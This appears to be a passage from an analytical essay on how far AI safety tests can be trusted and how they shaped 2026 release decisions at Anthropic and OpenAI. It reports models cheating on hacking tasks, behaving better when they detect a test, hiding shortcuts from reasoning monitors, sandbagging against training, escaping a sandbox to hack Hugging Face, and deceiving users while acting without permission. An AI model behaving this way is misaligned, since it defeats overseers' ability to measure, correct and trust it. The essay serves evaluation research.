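Consistency also has to be measured separately from ability. In *SO-Arena* (2026), a comparison of 18 models, the two most reliable ranked only eighth and sixth on performance. Its measure of reliability included whether a model kept its answer when the options were reordered. A consistent model can still give misleading answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, reports that a model called Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on about 21% of opposing personality questions. A safety questionnaire that checked only for repeated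 answers would miss those contradictions.

### How much depends on the prompt

A prompt that brings out one model's full ability may do little for another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *EvalDetectBench*, which measures how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models conversation transcripts and asked questions such as whether the conversation looked like part of a benchmark. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues instead chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, using a fifth of the transcripts to choose them.

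The researchers scored the models by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The old questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study, which scored 0.78 and 0.83. But GPT-5.4 scored almost no higher with tailored questions, and the researchers say testers can't know in advance which models a fixed set of questions will measure poorly.

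A safety test could therefore deserve a high grade for elicitation on one model and a low grade on the next, and the testers would see only a lower score.

More effort doesn't help equally on every task either. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

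Prompts also affect whether a model does the task at all. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes an experiment by the security company Dreadnode, in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Auditors checked all 1,518 runs. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Telling them not to cheat, with increasingly explicit warnings, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning. (With only 23 runs per model under each set of instructions, some of those increases may be chance.)

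An earlier audit by NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from CyBench, the set of hacking challenges that Kwa places at level 4. Anyone who relied on that figure for newer models would have trusted their pass rates far too much. Cheating inflates scores, as memorised answers do. In a hacking test, an inflated score leads to caution, but in a test of whether a model can find faults in another AI's work, it would make a developer overconfident.

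### Models that recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Anthropic's models improved the most, from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures probably overstate how much suspicion models would show unprompted, because the researchers asked the models outright. The researchers also assumed that the models answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble any one company's traffic. In a separate comparison, six models labelled real coding conversations as tests about half the time, and the result depended partly on which model had written the replies.

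*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from models' internal activity. In all six models it covers, researchers could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A model can therefore carry this information without mentioning it, so testers who search its answers for the word "test" may not find anything.

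A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year by Knecht and colleagues, in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. This result may not hold for newer models.

In November 2026, a blogger tested this on two of Anthropic's models with a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The blogger ran it with and without an opening sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took a shortcut, as reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026).

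| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. Even Fable 5.2's 34% rate without the sentence may be too low, since it could have recognised the honeypot in some runs anyway.

On a larger set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. The lower rate may not mean that Fable 5.2 is more honest. When peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, it exploited the flaw. The blogger tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and differs mainly in how it treats recognisable traps. If so, the honeypots worked as a measure of cheating for Opus 5.5 but not for its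 successor.

The work took a couple of days, and the comparison with and without the sentence covered only one task. A reader's comment also made the blogger less sure of the original title, which called Fable 5.2 very paranoid. The 34% and 7% figures are not precise rates, but a difference of 27 points in one model and 4 in its predecessor is hard to ignore.

Anthropic's own audits also suggest that awareness of being tested can change what a model does. An investigator used tools to read a model's internal states, and a second model judged whether that awareness had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of which way those choices changed, or by how much. If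 the model became more careful, the audit would be too favourable, but if it treated the situation as harmless fiction, it might behave worse than it would in reality. Nobody can correct the score without knowing the direction of the change.

Testers can respond by varying the cues, as the blogger did, or by intervening inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to behave during tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires. One evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the test.

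### Deliberate underperformance

The usual safeguard against a model that underperforms on purpose is further training, as in Kwa's example at level 7. Researchers tested this safeguard on models they had built to resist it. Under one common kind of training, these models held back on chosen tasks while doing as well as before or better on others. So a poor result after training doesn't prove that the ability is missing. But the researchers could detect the models by monitoring their written reasoning, monitoring only their actions, or adding random noise to their weights, so simple versions of this behaviour seem detectable.

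It is much harder to say how often evaluators would detect this behaviour in a leading model, because researchers created all the known cases. A leading model that learned the behaviour by itself might do it less neatly than an engineered one, which would make it easier to catch. It might also do it only when it detected signs of a test, or give more convincing innocent explanations.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* offers a way around part of this problem. It presents tests of two abilities that a model would need to deceive its developers: understanding its own situation and getting around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't deceive its developers in real use. The argument could fail if a model failed the tests on purpose, although a model that could do so convincingly would already have much of the ability being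 tested. Testers would therefore need other evidence that the model was trying.

The argument also works only while models fail the tests, however well Google DeepMind designed them. Better recognition of tests is a sign that models understand more about their situation, so the argument may not be safe to rely on for long.

### Training that changes what a measure means

Many monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, because models have often revealed it there. Models can stop revealing it during training.

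Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

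A monitor that checked only the words would have shown cheating falling by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The monitor's software and its accuracy at detecting the words could have stayed the same throughout.

In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so it's fairly likely that the pressure caused the change. But a single comparison between small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model, and the two percentages shouldn't be applied to Gemini 4 Argon.

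*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests that avoiding direct penalties on a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning honest. Researchers trained openly available models with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem, even though the penalty was not designed to make them hide anything.

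A grade for a test that relies on a model's written reasoning should depend on how the developer trained the model, and outsiders usually don't know enough about that training. A developer could easily keep quoting a monitor's old detection rate after a training change that seemed unrelated to monitoring.

### Whether a test can earn the top levels

Tests of everyday cheating could probably reach Kwa's level 7 today, the first level that requires attempts to detect manipulated scores. A team could run each task with and without cues that suggest a test, include some models known to underperform on purpose, read a sample of the runs, and compare the results with ordinary work that nobody designed as a trap. The Dreadnode auditors and the blogger each did some of this with modest resources, although the blogger complained about the expense.

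But the team would have earned level 7 only for the models it had checked. Its work wouldn't show that the next model would respond to the same traps in the same way, and Fable 5.2 apparently didn't. Level 9, which requires accuracy even against a deceptive superintelligence, looks out of reach by this route, because no number of successes against weaker models would establish it. The testers would need an argument for why greater intelligence wouldn't help a model beat the test, and none of these experiments provides one.

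Recent evidence on how long level 7 would last is discouraging. Four days before the Fable 5.2 post, the same blogger reported that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that someone is testing them. *Humanity's First Exam* chose questions in May and June that at least one model had gotten wrong, and by November the best models were getting nearly all of them right on a single try.

Anthropic's tests for influence campaigns also lost much of their value between models. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Opus 5 without the usual refusals was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. It called the result for the later Mythos 5.1 inconclusive. The score was in the range for one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, but the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. The Opus 5 test may well have used simulated targets too, but that weakness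 matters less when a model does badly even against easy targets.

A maturity grade should therefore expire. By default, it should lapse when a developer tests a new leading model, or changes training in a way that could affect the behaviour being measured. A calendar date is also useful, because testers can learn something new about a model after its release. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Outsiders didn't know this when it came out, because nobody had yet built the benchmark that revealed it. Any grade that assumed the model couldn't do this was wrong from the start, and would have stayed wrong for months if it expired only with the next model.

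### Is regular re-testing enough?

One could reasonably reply that this is too complicated and that developers should simply rerun their tests. People found each of the changes above by running a test, in some cases within days. A model with fixed weights doesn't drift by itself, and developers already test every new model. Keeping the same test for years also lets people compare models, which would be harder if its grade kept lapsing and developers kept replacing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* presents a tool for detecting when a model's behaviour has shifted between one test and the next.

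Rerunning a test is enough to detect a fault whenever the fault shows up in the score, as it does for many tests. For example, a repeat run will show if models have become less consistent or have started getting everything right.

Repeating the same test doesn't reveal a fault that improves the score. Someone who had only repeated the honeypots would have seen cheating fall from 30% to 10% and taken that as an improvement. Someone who had only repeated the word search in Google's run would have seen a fall of 61%. The blogger learned more by comparing the honeypots with a flawed ordinary task, and Google by comparing the word search with the solutions themselves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* acknowledges this limit and calls awareness of being tested the blind spot of any test based on behaviour. Its tool measures that awareness but doesn't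 remove it.

So the developer has to re-check the test as well as the model, and an expiry date gives it a reason to. The re-check could be short if little had changed. A test of factual knowledge might pass its re-checks for years with fresh questions, while a honeypot might need new evidence for every model.

How strict to be depends partly on how well these experiments represent real releases. Researchers told models outright that they were in a test, or built models to hold back, which probably makes the problem look worse than it usually is. But the experiments may also understate the problem, because they mostly used short tasks, small training runs or openly available models. A company releasing a model to millions of people faces long conversations, private tools and a model that may be more capable than any in the published experiments. A developer can narrow the gap by repeating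 the comparisons on its own model with samples of its own traffic, which outsiders can't do.

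## What AI release decisions have rested on

Anthropic, OpenAI and outside reviewers have published enough about several decisions made in 2026 to show roughly which tests mattered and how much the decisions depended on them. For some of these decisions, it's also possible to judge whether a maturity grade would have changed the result.

### How tests are supposed to inform a release

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described when its members use each kind of assessment. If a new model is well behind the leading models, comparing it with older ones is usually enough. A more capable model may need a bottleneck assessment, and a model that removes every known bottleneck may need a trial with novices.

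The closer a model is to a danger threshold, the more accurate the test has to be. Suppose a developer would start to worry at a score of 60%, and the test could easily be wrong by 15 points. A model that scores 20% is well below the threshold even allowing for that error, but a model that scores 50% may be above it. The same test, with the same maturity grade, could therefore be adequate for one release and useless for the next.

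The Frontier Model Forum also says that a valid assessment must draw out the model's full ability, treat all models alike, include suitable controls, and allow for statistical error. For biological weapons, testers can compare a novice using the model with a human expert. If the novice does much worse on key technical tasks, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this comparison assumes the danger becomes unacceptable only near expert level. It also suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because better prompts and tools often appear soon after a release.

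These are sensible standards, but the same document says that developers often don't do enough to check the validity of benchmarks. It describes good practice among the forum's member companies, so it can't show how well they followed that practice in any particular decision.

### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low

Anthropic published its first formal argument about misalignment as practice for possible future obligations (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 report, which covers models up to mid-July, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

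Anthropic bases the August argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic does not know about. Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

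Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the first leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and two others are each three times as likely to look reassuring for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. If both look reassuring and they are independent, the chance falls to about 3%. If they rest on the same tests, they count only once, and the chance is about 8%. A grade for each test wouldn't reveal this overlap.

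Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

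The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms. If a method would produce a "low" rating whether the risk was low or somewhat higher, readers learn very little from the rating. They would have to rely on whatever else they knew about the models, as METR largely did.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, so the company doesn't seem to have softened the conclusions. However, METR hadn't checked them with new tests of its own.

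A low grade for the alignment tests would have given readers much the same warning as METR did. It probably wouldn't have changed METR's best guess, which didn't depend much on those tests. A low grade would matter more for a later model that could clearly cause a catastrophe, because Anthropic would then need the alignment tests and safeguards to support the conclusion.

Limits on capability also affect whether the alignment tests can be trusted. In an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that previous versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing, but judged that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. That judgment may well have been right, but like Google DeepMind's argument from failed stealth tests, it holds only until models get better at deceiving people.

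### When tests of research ability ran out

METR's confidence that capabilities were limited depended on being able to measure them, which was getting harder. One of the main dangers Anthropic considers is that a model could automate research and development (R&D), including the research that produces more powerful AI.

Anthropic's evidence that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 included a survey of how its staff used the model. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Among other problems, the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

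METR eventually agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release. Its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate R&D in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. A maturity grade could have exposed the weak survey earlier, but the model would probably still have been released, since the conclusion seems to have been correct.

The lack of public reports is decent evidence in this case, because if a widely available model could do a research team's job, many people would notice and some would talk about it. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, which a competent model would try to hide. METR (2026), in a separate review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, also gave some weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident. Neither record would have been available to someone deciding whether to release the model.

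For the next generation, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but didn't get one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made mistakes such as misreading subtle instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success. The results also fitted the existing trend, and limited information from Anthropic supported that reading.

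A grade like Kwa's should have fallen in this case. The 38 tasks could still show that Mythos 5 was better than an early version of Mythos Preview, but they no longer gave the upper bound that a release needs. METR said so plainly and asked for more time, more tests and more information from the developer. A formal grade would have added little for readers of METR's summary, though it might have helped people who saw only the conclusion.

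By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. For its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests itself. Anthropic's information may have been more useful than another set of saturated tasks, but it is harder to grade because outsiders can't repeat an interview.

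According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of R&D ability had saturated by August, and the company kept its rating at "low" but with noticeably less confidence. It judged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

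### A threshold crossed on a forecast

METR then got much better access and published two documents on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible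 interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, as they would with a maturity grade based on that evidence.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

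Anthropic relied on a forecast when it declared a warning early. No grade for a test of current models would have changed that decision, and a rule that required a mature test first might have delayed it. The US Army also relied on a forecast when it started Future Combat Systems, but it used the forecast to go ahead before its technologies were ready. If Anthropic's forecast is wrong, the company may take some precautions sooner than it needed to, which would be a far less expensive mistake than the Army's.

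It's less clear how much a crossed threshold restricts the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Waivers gave weapon programmes similar flexibility, and a better readiness assessment made little difference when officials were determined to continue.

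### A danger OpenAI couldn't rule out

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI slowed down without having established that Astra was dangerous, because its internal tests hadn't shown that it was safe.

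OpenAI also responded that summer to an incident in which agents built on its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted one on 28 August. A grade for OpenAI's existing safety tests would have made little difference to this pause, because the company was responding to an actual escape.

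The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, reacted differently to similar concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By late September, both companies had reported slowing some training to improve safety. The August disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept and how far to trust safeguards, and two companies could easily disagree about those questions even if they agreed on a test's grade.

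OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. It was the first model the company placed at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying customers would follow within days. The most powerful hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

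OpenAI's own later judgement appears to justify the August caution. The final decision also depended on different tests, because once OpenAI treated the dangerous ability as present, a more mature hacking test could do little to support the release. The company needed evidence that its safeguards would hold. OpenAI describes Astra as much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards), and cites its own tests along with internal and external attacks on the model.

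A maturity grade would have been most useful for those safeguard tests. A model that is "more resistant than its predecessor" could still fail against a patient attacker, and Astra's greater skill makes each successful attack more harmful. If attackers succeeded half as often but each success did three times the damage, the expected harm would rise by 50%. OpenAI also added a welcome alignment test that can block internal use of a model, but it could prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face only if it can detect that kind of behaviour.

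### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it wouldn't release Astra because the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports the reasons for the decision from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

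The alignment tests seem to have decided this case. OpenAI hasn't shown that the tests would meet Kwa's upper levels, but they didn't need to, because the company was comparing two of its own models and many faults in the tests would have affected both. For example, graders that were too quick to call an answer deceptive would probably have been too harsh on the older model as well. Test recognition is also an unlikely explanation for a worse result, since a model that recognises a test usually has reason to behave better in it.

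A low maturity grade probably wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision, and it shouldn't have. If company policy had let only mature tests block a release, someone who wanted to keep the October date could have used the grade to dismiss the researchers' concerns.

Later models will presumably face the same tests. The comparison will then be harder to interpret, because a successor's better score, like Fable 5.2's on the honeypots, may not mean that it is more honest. OpenAI would need much better evidence to release the successor than it needed to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

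### What the rules ask of tests

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to setting standards for the tests themselves. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, its safety and security chapter calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that the result shouldn't come from a fault in the method, that it should be informative about behaviour outside the test, and that others should be able to reproduce it under the same conditions. Testers also have to draw out a model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, and reduce the risk that the model deceives them.

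A test that met all of these requirements would deserve a high grade on most of the scales discussed so far. But the code doesn't set levels for these qualities, so the company and the regulator still have to decide how much external validity is enough for a given release. Berriche and colleagues couldn't recover most of the test settings from benchmark documentation, which suggests that even reproducibility, seemingly the easiest of the three, will take some work.

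The United States has started with the companies' internal controls. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such standards could require a company to run its tests on time, keep records and tell senior managers about bad results without requiring anyone to show that the tests work.

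Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

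That seems right for the most important question, whether a model is safe. Auditors could still do useful work on narrower questions. An accountant with no theory of misalignment could discover that a missing survey answer was counted as a "no", or that a developer changed a threshold after seeing the scores. But people might mistake a clean audit of the procedure for a finding that the model is safe.

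### Evidence for caution and evidence for release

OpenAI was right to act on tests that may have been immature, but it doesn't follow that a good result on the same tests would have justified a release. The difference comes from the two kinds of mistake a test can make. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and compare two hypothetical tests:

| | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
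|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 50% | 10% | 36% | 6% |
| Test B | 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |

Test A misses half of the dangerous models. When it flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous still rises from 10% to 36%, which is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a pass lowers that chance only to 6%. Tests that tempt a model to cheat probably have the same limit, since a model that cheats has shown that it will cheat, while one that doesn't may have recognized the test.

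Test B is also crude, because it flags most harmless models, but a pass is very reassuring. Comparing a new model with an older one can work this way. If the new model is clearly worse at everything relevant, the developer can be fairly confident that it is no more dangerous, even though many harmless models would fail the comparison. So an immature test can sometimes support a release, if the developer knows that it rarely misses a dangerous model. For misalignment, nobody has a good set of dangerous models to check that on.

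The two mistakes also usually differ in how much harm they do. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to lean towards testing too many models, since missing a harmful ability is worse than running an extra assessment. This is a strong argument for small, reversible steps, such as more testing or a two-week pause. It is a weaker argument for withholding a model indefinitely, because a faulty test could then deprive people of something useful. Managers may also learn to ignore real warnings if false alarms are frequent.

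This standard would not block every release, even though nobody has a mature test for misalignment, because a developer doesn't have to rest its whole case on such a test. METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages with extra safeguards. The first approach can be reasonable while models are well short of being able to cause a catastrophe, and the second while the safeguards hold. METR's trouble finding tasks hard enough for Mythos 5 suggests that it will get harder to show that models are well short of that ability.

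A developer could also take the wrong lesson from this asymmetry. If tests can only delay a release, a company that wants to ship has a reason to run fewer of them, or to stop once the results are good enough. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers looked for them. A company that hadn't looked would have had no alarming results and might have released the model on schedule.
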